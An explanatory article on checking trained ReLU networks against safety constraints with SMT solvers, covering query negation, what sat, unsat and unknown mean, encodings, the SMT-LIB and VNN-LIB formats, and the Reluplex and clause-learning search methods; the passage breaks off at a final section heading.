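# Checking neural networks against safety constraints with SMT solvers: what each answer means

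## What is a solver asked when it checks a network for safety?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove how a trained neural network behaves over a whole range of inputs. One of its main tools is the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that checks whether any choice of values can make a logical formula over numbers true. The user supplies the network, a range of inputs and a safety constraint, such as a limit that a controller's output must never exceed. The solver proves that the constraint holds for the whole range, finds an input that breaks it, or stops without deciding.

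### Networks, formulas and solvers

A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes a layer as f(Ax + b), where A holds the weights, b holds the biases and f is the activation function. Most verification work concerns the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x). A ReLU is *active* if the sum is positive, in which case it passes the sum on unchanged, and *inactive* if the sum is negative, in which case it outputs 0.

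Training sets a network's weights and biases to specific numbers, such as 0.33 or −1.03, which do not change while the network runs. A trained network is therefore a fixed function, though its formula is very long.

Here is a short one, which will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
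- y = h1 + h2

All the weights are 1 or −1 and the biases are 0. At the input (0.9, 0.1) the first difference is 0.8, so h1 = 0.8. The second is −0.8, so h2 = 0, and y = 0.8. Unless the inputs are equal, one difference is positive and the other negative, so y is always the distance between x1 and x2.

Bollig gives a network with three hidden ReLUs that computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. Few networks are this easy to read. His second example has the same shape but less tidy weights, and it returns 3.049 for the input (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9). It appears to approximate the maximum, but you can't tell from the weights or a handful of outputs how large the error is for other inputs.

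A *formula* here is a statement with variables in it, which may be true for some values and false for others. The formulas for ReLU networks belong to linear real arithmetic. They compare weighted sums of variables using signs such as ≤ and =, and join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". A formula is *satisfiable* if at least one choice of values makes it true, and *unsatisfiable* if none does. For example, "a + b = 1 and a > 0.8 and b > 0.1" is satisfiable, because a = 0.85 and b = 0.15 make it true. Changing the last part to b > 0.3 makes the formula unsatisfiable, because a and b would then add up to more than 1.1.

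An SMT solver answers such questions for formulas with far more variables. SAT solvers, which are older, work only with variables that are true or false. The "theories" in SMT's name are sets of rules for other kinds of object, in this case real numbers, and an SMT solver uses those rules to detect that the second formula above contradicts itself. A ReLU can also be written as a formula, because "active or inactive" is an "or" between two simple cases, so a whole trained network can become part of a formula.

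### Why the solver gets the negation

A safety constraint says something about every input in a region. In their 2010 paper Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, wrote it as: for all x in the input region, the network's output lies between l and h. Their examples of such limits include the reach of an industrial robot arm and the dose of a drug. More generally:

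*for all x in the region, the output at x is allowed.*

An SMT solver, however, looks for values that make a formula true. If it is given the running example and the requirement y ≤ 0.6 as it stands, it could answer "satisfiable" and return (0.5, 0.5), where y = 0. That answer is correct but useless, because it shows only that one input meets the requirement.

So the user turns the requirement round. "All inputs behave" is false exactly when some input misbehaves, which means the constraint holds exactly when the following statement is false:

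*there exists x in the region such that the output at x is not allowed.*

The solver receives a formula called the *query*, which combines the network, the input region, and the negation of the output requirement. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) expresses the query as a search for an x that satisfies P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x)), where P describes the input region, f is the network, and Q is the output requirement.

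Formulas can also contain "for all" directly, so the negation is partly a matter of convenience. But solvers have difficulty with "for all". The documentation for cvc5, a widely used solver, lists such quantifiers in *SMT Solver Outputs* as a case where the solver may stop without an answer. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), which checks networks meant to certify that a control system is stable, turns its "for all" condition into separate "there exists" queries because solvers handle these efficiently in practice. The "there exists" form needs no explicit quantifier because, as Bollig points out, a satisfiability question already reads its free variables as "is there a value for this?".

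This convention is now standard, but the notation varies. In the formula above, Q stands for the behaviour that the user wants. In *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022), a query also has a P and a Q, but Q usually describes the *undesirable* behaviour, so no "not" appears. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, also use their output property to describe the violation. Under the rules of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers (solvers specialised for networks), each specification defines a counterexample, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Anyone reading a specification file for the first time should check whether it describes the desired behaviour or the violation.

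We can check two constraints on the running example over the square where x1 and x2 both run from 0 to 1. The first is "y is at most 1.5", so we ask the solver for an input in the square with y > 1.5. Two numbers between 0 and 1 are never more than 1 apart, so no such input exists and the query is unsatisfiable. The second is "y is at most 0.6", so we ask for an input in the square with y > 0.6. This query is satisfiable, for instance by (0.9, 0.1), where y = 0.8.

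### Sat, unsat, unknown

Solvers print their answers as *sat*, *unsat* or *unknown*.

Sat means that some input in the region breaks the safety constraint. The solver also returns one such input, a *counterexample*, which anyone can check by running the network on it. For "y is at most 0.6", the counterexample might be (0.9, 0.1), (0, 1) or any other point in the region far enough from the diagonal.

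Unsat means that no input in the region breaks the constraint. The cvc5 documentation calls this "a quite strong statement". It covers infinitely many inputs, so running the network on any single input can't confirm it. The result applies only to the region in the query. If the region let x1 rise to 2, the running example would break the limit of 1.5 at (2, 0).

Unknown means that the solver stopped without deciding. It may have run out of time or memory, or its method may be too coarse for the problem. In the running example, a crude program might calculate that h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. Each step is correct, but the calculation ignores the fact that h1 and h2 are never positive together. The program can't rule out y > 1.5, and it hasn't found an input that produces it. If it goes no further, it has to report unknown, even though the constraint holds.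 An unknown is therefore not evidence of either danger or safety. VNN-COMP gives it zero points, compared with ten for a correct proof or counterexample.

The word "failed" is ambiguous here because it can describe either the search for a violation or the safety check. An unsatisfiable query means the search failed, which is good news. If the query is satisfiable, the solver has found a violation, so the safety check failed. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an SMT solver built for ReLU networks, uses the word for the search. It calls the underlying algorithm's rule that ends in unsat "Failure" and the rule that ends in sat "Success". In Pulina and Tacchella's tool, success and failure refer to the safety claim instead. The tool exits "successfully" when it has shown the network safe, and reports an unsuccessful verification when it has found a real violation.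 Someone whose solver timed out may also say that the run failed.

It is safer to say that the constraint *holds*, that an input *violates* it, or that the question is still *undecided*.

### How this differs from testing

A tester picks an input, runs the network, and checks whether the output breaks the constraint. If it does, the tester has a counterexample as good as one from a solver. If it doesn't, the tester has learned only that the network meets the constraint on that input.

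This matters more when violations are rare. In the running example, the inputs with y > 0.6 fill two corners that cover 16% of the square, and ten random tests will hit at least one of these corners about five times in six. The constraint "y is at most 0.99" also fails, but only on two tiny triangles that cover one ten-thousandth of the square, and a thousand random tests have roughly a 90% chance of missing both. The two queries are much the same for a solver. Trying every input is impractical even for this two-input example, because a standard 32-bit number has more than a billion possible values between 0 and 1, which makes about 10¹⁸ pairs. Pulina and Tacchella rule out exhaustive testing for the same reason and note that random sampling can give only a probabilistic guarantee.

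In their own experiment, they trained a network with three hidden neurons to predict the position of the end of a PUMA 500 industrial robot arm along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. All 141 training examples had positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and they counted a network as safe if its predictions never left that range. The network was good by the usual standards. When they held out each example in turn and tested on it, the typical error was 0.024 metres and the largest was 0.123.

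The solver still helped find joint angles that pushed the prediction outside ±0.35 metres, and then outside wider limits of ±0.45 and ±0.55. This network's neurons used a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU, so the solver worked on a simplified version of the network and the tool rechecked each candidate on the real one. The first range in the series that could be proved was ±0.575 metres, about 64% wider than the intended ±0.35. For one set of joint angles found in the search, the network predicted 0.484 metres for the position of the end of the arm, while a simulator gave 0.17. That error was more than twice the largest one in the held-out tests. Testing many more than 141 examples might also have found some of these inputs, but no number of passing tests would have proved the ±0.575 limit.

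### A short history

*Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a survey by Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), traces attempts to verify neural networks rigorously back to the early 2000s, mostly in avionics. It treats Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 robot-arm paper as the start of work that uses automated reasoning tools. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) then ran the general-purpose SMT solvers of the day on queries of this sort about tiny networks, and described such queries as an outstanding challenge for those solvers. Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that even dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

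Interest revived in the mid-2010s, after researchers discovered that minimal changes to an image could make an otherwise accurate network misclassify it. This gave the field a constraint that could be stated for almost any classifier, *local robustness*, which requires that small changes to a given input do not change the network's decision. Solvers designed specifically for networks appeared in 2017. One of them, Reluplex, extended the simplex method, a classic algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs directly. Katz and colleagues used it on prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

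VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, many of which are no longer SMT solvers in the narrow sense. The winner, α,β-CROWN, mainly computes bounds on what each neuron can output and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. The tools still have to answer the same question as in 2010, but the field did not state it with full precision until 2026. Version 1.0 of the competition's specification language did not formally define what a query meant. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all of its assertions true together, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

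## How do the weights and the safety constraint become a formula?

A program can write the query because a trained ReLU network performs only two kinds of operation. Each weighted sum becomes a linear equation, and each ReLU becomes a constraint that links two variables.

### Two variables for each neuron

The encoding has one variable for a neuron's weighted sum and another for the value after the ReLU. In the running example, let b1 and b2 stand for the sums before the ReLUs, and keep h1 and h2 for the values after them. The network becomes:

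- b1 = x1 − x2
- b2 = x2 − x1
- h1 = ReLU(b1)
- h2 = ReLU(b2)
- y = h1 + h2

The weights are the coefficients in these equations, but they are hard to see here because they are all 1 or −1. A neuron with weights 0.33 and −1.03 and a bias of 0.5 would give the equation b = 0.33·x1 − 1.03·x2 + 0.5.

In a deeper network, each later sum uses the "after" variables of the previous layer. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) writes out a network with three ReLUs in this way. In the notation used here, its equations are b1 = x1 − x2, b2 = −2·h1, b3 = h1 and y = h2 + 2·h3. The query is whether inputs between 1 and 2 can produce an output of −1 or less. It is unsatisfiable because y is the sum of two values that are never negative.

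These equations are linear because the weights are known numbers. If the weights were also unknown, the formula would contain products of unknowns and would no longer be linear.

The encoding grows with the size of the network. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, five inputs and five outputs, it needs 610 variables and 305 equations. The network's approximately 13,000 weights and biases are constants in those equations.

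### Three ways to write a ReLU

Linear equations can't express a ReLU by themselves, because its graph bends at zero. The most direct solution is an "or" between two linear cases:

*(b ≥ 0 and h = b) or (b ≤ 0 and h = 0)*

Both cases allow b = 0, and both give h = 0 there. General-purpose SMT solvers accept this form. Their standard input language, SMT-LIB, also has an if-then-else construct, *ite*, which can express the same constraint in one line by setting h equal to b if b ≥ 0, and to 0 otherwise.

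Mixed-integer solvers, which come from the field of optimisation, take lists of linear inequalities with no "or" between them. But they do allow variables that can only be 0 or 1. Let d be such a variable, with 1 meaning active and 0 meaning inactive, and let M be a constant at least as large as any value b can reach in either direction. The ReLU becomes:

- h ≥ 0
- −M(1 − d) ≤ b − h ≤ M(1 − d)
- h ≤ M·d and b ≤ M·d

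If d = 1, the middle line forces h to equal b, and the last line has no effect. If d = 0, the last line forces h to be 0 and b to be at most 0, and the middle line has no effect. Katz and colleagues use two 0/1 variables for this, one for "on" and one for "off".

M must be large enough to cover the range of b1 and b2. In the running example both lie between −1 and 1, so M = 1 is enough. With M = 0.5, the formula would have no solution for inputs more than 0.5 apart. The query y > 0.6 would then be unsatisfiable, even though the input (0.9, 0.1) breaks the limit.

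A solver can also treat the ReLU as a basic constraint. Reluplex does this with a predicate ReLU(b, h), which is true exactly when h = max(0, b). The network is then a list of constraints with no "or" in it, and the solver can postpone the choice between active and inactive. Isac and colleagues add a third variable for each neuron, a = h − b, which is never negative. "Active" then means b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, while "inactive" means b ≤ 0 and h ≤ 0. The solver can try either case by changing bounds, without adding an equation.

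All three encodings describe the same function, but they are not equally easy to solve. Katz and colleagues compared them on eight simple satisfiable queries about two of the aircraft networks, with a four-hour limit. Four general-purpose SMT solvers received the if-then-else version; two solved no queries and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, solved three, and Reluplex solved all eight. The SMT solvers also used exact arithmetic, which is slower, so the encoding was not the only difference.

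### Other kinds of layer

A convolution, the standard layer in image networks, computes weighted sums over small patches of the image, using the same weights for each patch. It therefore becomes linear equations like any other layer, but many of the coefficients are zero.

Batch normalisation rescales values using a mean and spread fixed during training. At run time it multiplies each value by one constant and adds another, which is also linear. Layer normalisation computes the mean and spread from the current input, so it divides one unknown by another. A VNN-COMP benchmark on vision transformers, a kind of image network, replaces layer normalisation with batch normalisation and uses shallower, narrower networks, because transformers are so hard to verify.

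Max-pooling passes on the largest of several values. Like the ReLU, it is *piecewise linear*, which means that it consists of a finite number of linear cases. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, the description of Reluplex's successor, encode m = max(p, q) with two extra variables:

*m − p = a1, m − q = a2, a1 ≥ 0, a2 ≥ 0, and (a1 ≤ 0 or a2 ≤ 0)*

The result is at least as large as p and q, and it equals one of them.

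The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is a curve that no finite number of straight pieces can reproduce, so a formula in linear arithmetic can only approximate it. Marabou can replace such a curve with linear constraints that enclose it. If the solver then finds values that don't lie on the curve, a refinement step tightens the constraints and the search continues. In 2024 this step covered only the sigmoid and the related tanh function.

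Softmax turns a classifier's scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so it contains both exponentials and a division. This is rarely a problem at the end of a classifier, because softmax keeps the scores in the same order. A query about which class scores highest can leave softmax out and compare the scores directly. Transformers also use softmax between their layers, where the query has to include it.

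### The running example as a file

Here is the query y > 1.5 in SMT-LIB. Operators come before their arguments, so `(- x1 x2)` means x1 − x2. A semicolon starts a comment.

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const x2 Real)
(declare-const b1 Real)
(declare-const b2 Real)
(declare-const h1 Real)
(declare-const h2 Real)
(declare-const y Real)

; input region
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x1) (<= x1 1.0)))
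(assert (and (<= 0.0 x2) (<= x2 1.0)))

; network
(assert (= b1 (- x1 x2)))
(assert (= b2 (- x2 x1)))
(assert (= h1 (ite (>= b1 0.0) b1 0.0)))
(assert (= h2 (ite (>= b2 0.0) b2 0.0)))
(assert (= y (+ h1 h2)))

; negated safety constraint
(assert (> y 1.5))

(check-sat)
```

QF_LRA stands for quantifier-free linear real arithmetic, where "quantifier-free" means without "for all" or "there exists". The solver looks for seven values that make all the assertions true at once. It prints *unsat* here, but *sat* if you change 1.5 to 0.6.

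The order of the assertions doesn't matter, and only the comments mark x1 as an input and y as an output. The solver treats the network, the region and the limit the same way, as constraints.

### Strict inequalities and missing negations

The negation of "at most" is "more than", so a non-strict limit (≤) produces a strict query (>). The running example's largest output is exactly 1, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the constraint "y is at most 1" holds and the query y > 1 is unsatisfiable. If the writer types y ≥ 1 by mistake, the solver can return (1, 0) even though that input doesn't violate the constraint.

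The opposite mistake is worse because it can make a false constraint look proven. The constraint "y is below 1" is false at (1, 0), where y = 1. Its negation is y ≥ 1, but if the writer enters y > 1 instead, the solver returns *unsat*.

Some tools don't accept strict inequalities. Ladner and colleagues report that Agate, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, didn't at the time of submission. For such tools, > can safely be replaced with ≥. The query y ≥ 1.5 covers every violation of "y is at most 1.5" and also the boundary itself, so *unsat* still proves the constraint. A *sat* answer needs further checking if the output is exactly 1.5, because that output satisfies the constraint.

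Leaving out the negation can also produce a false proof. For example, every input in the square violates the constraint "y is at least 3". If someone asserts y ≥ 3 instead of its negation, y < 3, the solver returns *unsat* because no input satisfies the constraint, and they may conclude that every input does.

Negation changes only the output requirement, because a violation still has to lie inside the input region. If the requirement has several parts, each comparison flips and "and" changes places with "or". For instance, "y ≥ 0.2 and y ≤ 0.7" becomes "y < 0.2 or y > 0.7". *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a compiler that automates this step. The user writes "for all", and the compiler produces the negated "there exists" query and records that the query's answer has to be reversed.

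### Common safety constraints

The simplest constraints are bounds on an output. The aircraft networks score five possible advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. One constraint that Katz and colleagues checked requires the score for "clear of conflict", the advisory to carry on as before, to be at most 1,500 when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The query is whether any input that meets those conditions gives a score above 1,500.

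Other constraints concern the network's choice. For example, if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must never choose "clear of conflict". An input violates this constraint if "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, so the query joins four comparisons with "and", one for each other advisory. If the other aircraft is close and approaching from the left, the network must always choose "strong right". An input violates this constraint if any other advisory scores lower than "strong right", so the query joins the four comparisons with "or". The query's writer must also decide whether a tie counts as a violation, which determines whether the comparisons are strict.

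Local robustness is an "always" constraint in a small region. Katz and colleagues define it for a given input and a distance δ. If no coordinate of the input changes by more than δ, the network's choice must stay the same. The region is a box around the input, and the query uses "or" to join one comparison for each of the other classes, which makes nine for a network that recognises the ten digits. The user can also submit the comparisons as nine separate queries, and the constraint holds if all nine are unsatisfiable.

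The running example has no classes, but we can require its output to change only slightly. At (0.9, 0.1) the output is 0.8. Let each input move by at most 0.05 and require the output to move by at most 0.1. The query is then:

*0.85 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.95, 0.05 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.15, and (y < 0.7 or y > 0.9)*

This is unsatisfiable. The difference between the inputs changes most when they move in opposite directions, and then it changes by exactly 0.1.

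Some constraints compare the network's behaviour on two inputs. A network is *monotonic* in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. The formula for checking this encodes the network twice, with the same weights but separate variables. In the running example, the first copy takes (x1, x2) and produces y, and the second takes (x1′, x2) and produces y′. The formula also requires x1 ≤ x1′ and y > y′. It is satisfiable because raising x1 from 0 to 0.5 while x2 stays at 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.5.

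*Global robustness* uses the same construction. It requires the outputs of any two inputs within δ of each other to differ by at most ε, whereas local robustness fixes one input in advance. The running example is globally robust whenever ε is at least 2δ. Two copies of the network contain twice as many ReLUs as one, and the inputs are no longer confined to a small region. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

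### The VNN-LIB format

Writing every neuron into an SMT-LIB file works for the running example but is awkward for a network with millions of weights. Most verifiers therefore read the network from a separate ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file, which many machine-learning tools can produce. The region and the negated constraint go into a VNN-LIB file. For the running example, this file would use only the variables x1, x2 and y, since the verifier builds the rest of the formula from the ONNX file.

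Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB was a subset of SMT-LIB's linear real arithmetic. By convention, variables starting with X were inputs and variables starting with Y were outputs. The format was easy to read but long-winded, because every input needed its own lines. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes a robustness constraint that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

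Version 1.0 also assumed a single network with one input array and one output array. Its constraints couldn't refer to hidden neurons or to a second copy of the network, and they couldn't use functions such as sine and cosine. So when a constraint didn't fit, benchmark designers often built part of it into the network.

The LinearizeNN benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, does this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. The controller's output has to stay within a band around a simpler linear model, and the band moves with the input. The benchmark's networks have an added connection that carries the inputs straight to the output layer, followed by a linear layer that does the comparison. In the running example, we can check that y is at most x1 + x2 in the same way, by adding a new output z = y − x1 − x2 and searching for an input that makes z > 0.

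The networks in the power-flow benchmark predict how to run an electricity grid. Their predictions must respect limits on generators, voltages and transmission lines, as well as the balance of power at each point in the grid. Checking some of these limits requires squares, sines and cosines, so the benchmark attaches a second component that calculates how much each limit is broken. The question in the VNN-LIB file is then only whether that amount can exceed a tolerance.

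These additions are legitimate, but the verifier then checks a different file from the one that runs in the real system, and a mistake in the added layers would affect the answer. Daggitt and colleagues also point out that when two copies of a network are merged into one file, the verifier can't detect that they are copies, so it can't reuse its results about one for the other. In a benchmark on database indexes, the original design was a tree of small networks in which one network's output selects the next. Verifiers couldn't easily handle that selection, so the benchmark uses a single larger network trained to replace the tree.

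Version 2.0, which Roy and colleagues presented in 2026, removes many of these restrictions. A query now declares its networks by name and gives the shape and number type of each input and output. It can declare several networks, networks with several inputs or outputs, and hidden values inside a network. Below a line that states the version, the monotonicity query for the running example looks like this (numbering starts at 0, so `X[0]` is x1):

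```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))

(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] U[0]) (<= U[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[1]) (<= X[1] 1.0) (== X[1] U[1])))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The line `(equal-to f)` declares that g is the same network as f. A similar keyword, `isomorphic-to`, covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as one network before and after retraining. In both cases the verifier can transfer bounds from one network to the other. The type `real` lets the verifier ignore rounding and treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. A stricter query would use a type such as `float32`, the 32-bit format that many networks use.

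Verifiers and benchmarks have started to switch to version 2.0. In VNN-COMP 2026, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions. Four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0, including one on monotonicity and one on pairs of isomorphic networks, both based on the aircraft networks. Some tools still fell back to the 1.0 files when they didn't support a construct in the 2.0 files.

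VNN-LIB 2.0 still allows only variables that belong to a network. Daggitt and colleagues give the example of a constraint on two quantities, here called p and q, where the network receives p + q and p − q. In SMT-LIB the writer can declare p and q and add two equations relating them to the network's inputs. In VNN-LIB the writer has to solve those equations first and replace p with half the sum of the inputs and q with half their difference. The same problem arises whenever engineers state a limit in metres or degrees but the network receives rescaled numbers. Doing this by hand would be tedious for an image with hundreds of pixels, but the compiler that Daggitt and colleagues describe does it automatically.

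## How does the solver search for a violating input?

Most of the constraints in a query are linear, and solvers have long had fast methods for those. The ReLUs are the hard part, and search methods differ mainly in how they handle them.

### The simplex method

The simplex method looks for values that satisfy a set of linear equations while keeping each variable between a lower and an upper bound. Optimisation adds a second phase that improves the solution. A satisfiability query needs only the first phase, since any solution is enough.

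In the running example, we search for y ≥ 0.7 instead of y > 0.6 because the basic method allows only non-strict bounds. Any output of at least 0.7 also breaks the limit of 0.6. The linear equations are still b1 = x1 − x2, b2 = x2 − x1 and y = h1 + h2.

The inputs lie between 0 and 1, h1 and h2 are at least 0, and b1 and b2 have no bounds yet. We leave out the ReLUs for now, so nothing connects b1 to h1 or b2 to h2.

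The method calculates the variables on the left, called *basic*, from the *non-basic* variables on the right. It starts with every variable at 0. All three equations then hold, but y is below its lower bound of 0.7. The method can change only non-basic variables directly, so it moves y to the right-hand side by solving the third equation for h1, which gives h1 = y − h2. This step is called a *pivot*. The method then sets y to 0.7, which makes h1 equal to 0.7 too. Every variable is now within its bounds, so the linear constraints are satisfiable.

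In larger problems, correcting one variable often pushes another out of bounds, so the method repeats these steps until every variable is within its bounds or one can't be corrected. Suppose h1 and h2 also had upper bounds of 0.3. The method would arrive at y = 0.7, h1 = 0.3 and h2 = 0.4. To lower h2, it would have to lower y or raise h1, but y is already at its lower bound and h1 at its upper bound, so it would stop and return unsat. Suitable rules for choosing the pivots guarantee that the method eventually stops.

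### Reluplex: repair first, split later

The solution with y = 0.7 is not a counterexample. It has x1 = x2 = 0, so b1 = 0, and a ReLU with input 0 outputs 0, but the solution has h1 = 0.7. Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, temporarily allows the two variables of a ReLU to have inconsistent values, just as simplex temporarily allows a variable to be out of bounds. It first corrects the variables that are out of bounds and then repairs the ReLUs.

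Reluplex can repair the first ReLU by raising b1 to 0.7 or by lowering h1 to 0. It chooses to raise b1. Because b1 is basic, Reluplex first pivots it with x1, which gives x1 = b1 + x2. Substituting this into the second equation gives b2 = −b1. Setting b1 to 0.7 then makes x1 = 0.7 and b2 = −0.7. Both ReLUs are now correct, since ReLU(0.7) = 0.7 and ReLU(−0.7) = 0, and every variable is within its bounds. Reluplex returns sat with the counterexample (0.7, 0), without having to assume that either ReLU was active or inactive.

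The other repair, lowering h1 to 0, doesn't work because it also lowers y to 0. Raising y back to 0.7 raises h1 again, which violates the ReLU constraint as before. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU, and when the count reaches five it makes a *case split*, which divides the query into two copies. One copy gets the extra bound b1 ≥ 0, which makes the ReLU active, so h1 = b1. The other gets b1 ≤ 0, so h1 = 0. Katz and colleagues chose five by experiment.

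Once the solver has split on every ReLU, only linear constraints remain, and the simplex method can decide those. Reluplex is therefore *complete*, meaning it would decide every query given enough time. It is also *sound*, meaning it returns unsat only when no solution exists. The proofs of both properties assume exact arithmetic, but the program used faster arithmetic that rounds.

### Tightening bounds

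The query y > 1.5 is unsatisfiable, so no series of repairs can succeed. The solver shows that the query is unsatisfiable by combining a case split with *bound tightening*, in which it uses the equations to narrow the range of each variable.

To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, the solver uses the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. For b1 = x1 − x2, this gives 1 − 0 = 1. The opposite choice gives the lower bound, 0 − 1 = −1. The range of b2 is the same. These ranges again give an upper bound of 2 on y, which is too loose to rule out y > 1.5.

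The solver now splits on the first ReLU. In the active half, b1 lies between 0 and 1 and h1 = b1. The pivot above gave b2 = −b1, so b2 is at most 0 and h2 = 0. Therefore y = b1, which is at most 1. In the inactive half, h1 = 0 and b1 lies between −1 and 0, so b2 lies between 0 and 1, and y = b2 is again at most 1. Both halves contradict y > 1.5. Since every input belongs to at least one of them, the query is unsatisfiable.

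The second ReLU needed no split because the new bounds fixed its state. This avoids many splits in larger networks. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to fix all the others.

The order of the splits matters too. Swisa and Katz give an example with the output −ReLU(2·x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 lies between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1. The query is whether the output can be −0.5 or less. If the solver splits on the first ReLU, the inactive half has x1 ≤ 0. Then x1 − x2 is also at most 0, so the output is 0 and the solver can rule out that half. If it splits on the second ReLU first, the inactive half gives only x1 ≤ x2, so the first ReLU could still be active or inactive.

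Solvers choose splits by rules of thumb, such as preferring a ReLU whose input range is balanced around zero. Swisa and Katz instead used reinforcement learning to train a model that chooses the splits in Marabou. The model reduced the average solving time on queries about the aircraft networks by 6% to 56% compared with Marabou's built-in rules.

### Relaxations

The solver can also improve on the bound of 2 without any split. A *relaxation* replaces a constraint with a looser one that is easier to reason about and still allows every original solution. If b lies between −1 and 1, the graph of the ReLU runs flat from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (1, 1). These three points form a triangle that contains the whole graph:

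*h ≥ 0, h ≥ b, h ≤ (b + 1)/2*

All three conditions are linear. Applying the last one to both ReLUs of the running example gives:

*y = h1 + h2 ≤ (b1 + 1)/2 + (b2 + 1)/2 = 1 + (b1 + b2)/2 = 1*

The last step uses b2 = −b1. It follows that y is at most 1, so y > 1.5 is unsatisfiable. The simple ranges allowed h1 and h2 to both equal 1. The triangle rules this out, because h1 can be 1 only if b1 is 1, and then b2 is −1 and h2 must be 0.

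For a ReLU whose input b lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the top edge of the triangle limits the output h to at most u(b − l)/(u − l). Tighter bounds on b make the triangle smaller, which gives tighter bounds in the next layer.

Relaxed constraints can allow combinations of values that the network can't produce. For the query y > 0.6, they allow the input (0.5, 0.5) with h1 = h2 = 0.5 and y = 1, although the network outputs 0 for that input. The solver then has to keep searching, usually by splitting a ReLU. In each half of the split, the ReLU is a straight line, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation.

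Katz and colleagues also describe the reverse technique, *under-approximation*, which removes solutions. If b can be as low as −0.0001, the solver can raise that lower bound to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. Any input it then finds is a real solution, but if it finds none, the original query is still undecided.

### Learning from contradictions

In a network with hundreds of ReLUs, the solver makes splits inside splits. SMT solvers organise this search with a scheme called DPLL(T). DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, is an algorithm from the early 1960s for formulas with true-or-false variables. The T stands for "theory".

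The scheme divides the work between a SAT solver and a *theory solver*. The SAT solver has one true-or-false variable for each ReLU, where "true" means active. It picks a ReLU and assumes a state for it. The theory solver then checks whether the linear constraints can still hold under the current assumptions. If the theory solver also finds that the bounds now fix the states of other ReLUs, the SAT solver sets those variables without splitting on them.

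If the constraints can't hold, the solver has to drop an assumption, but the latest one may have nothing to do with the contradiction. Katz and colleagues give the example of a solver that has made eight nested splits and then finds a contradiction that follows directly from the fifth. Splits six, seven and eight are irrelevant, so the solver can undo all three at once, which is called *back-jumping*.

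*Clause learning* also records the reason for the contradiction. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) illustrates this with five true-or-false variables, which we can read as the states of five ReLUs. The solver assumes at its third decision that ReLU 5 is inactive, and at its sixth that ReLU 1 is active. Known facts about the network then imply that ReLUs 2, 3 and 4 are active, which contradicts another known fact, that ReLUs 3 and 4 are never active together.

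The solver traces the contradiction back to only two assumptions, that ReLU 1 is active and that ReLU 5 is inactive. It records a *clause*, a statement built with "or": ReLU 1 is inactive or ReLU 5 is active. Then it jumps back to the third decision, where ReLU 5 is still inactive, so the clause immediately forces ReLU 1 to be inactive. The solver keeps the clause for the rest of the search, which rules out the same combination everywhere else.

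Duong and colleagues also follow a whole query through their solver, NeuralSAT. The network has two hidden neurons, here called p and q:

- p = ReLU(−0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1)
- q = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- z = q − p − 1

The solver checks whether the output z can be positive when x1 is between −1 and 1 and x2 is between −2 and 2. The first bounds give z ≤ 1, which doesn't rule out a positive output. The solver then assumes that q is inactive. This makes z at most −1, which contradicts z > 0, so the solver learns the clause "q is active". If q is active, x1 + x2 is at least 1, so the input to p is at least 0.5 and p is active too. With both states fixed, z = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5. This also contradicts z > 0, and the solver has no assumption left to undo, so it returns unsat after a single decision.

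### Why some queries are slow

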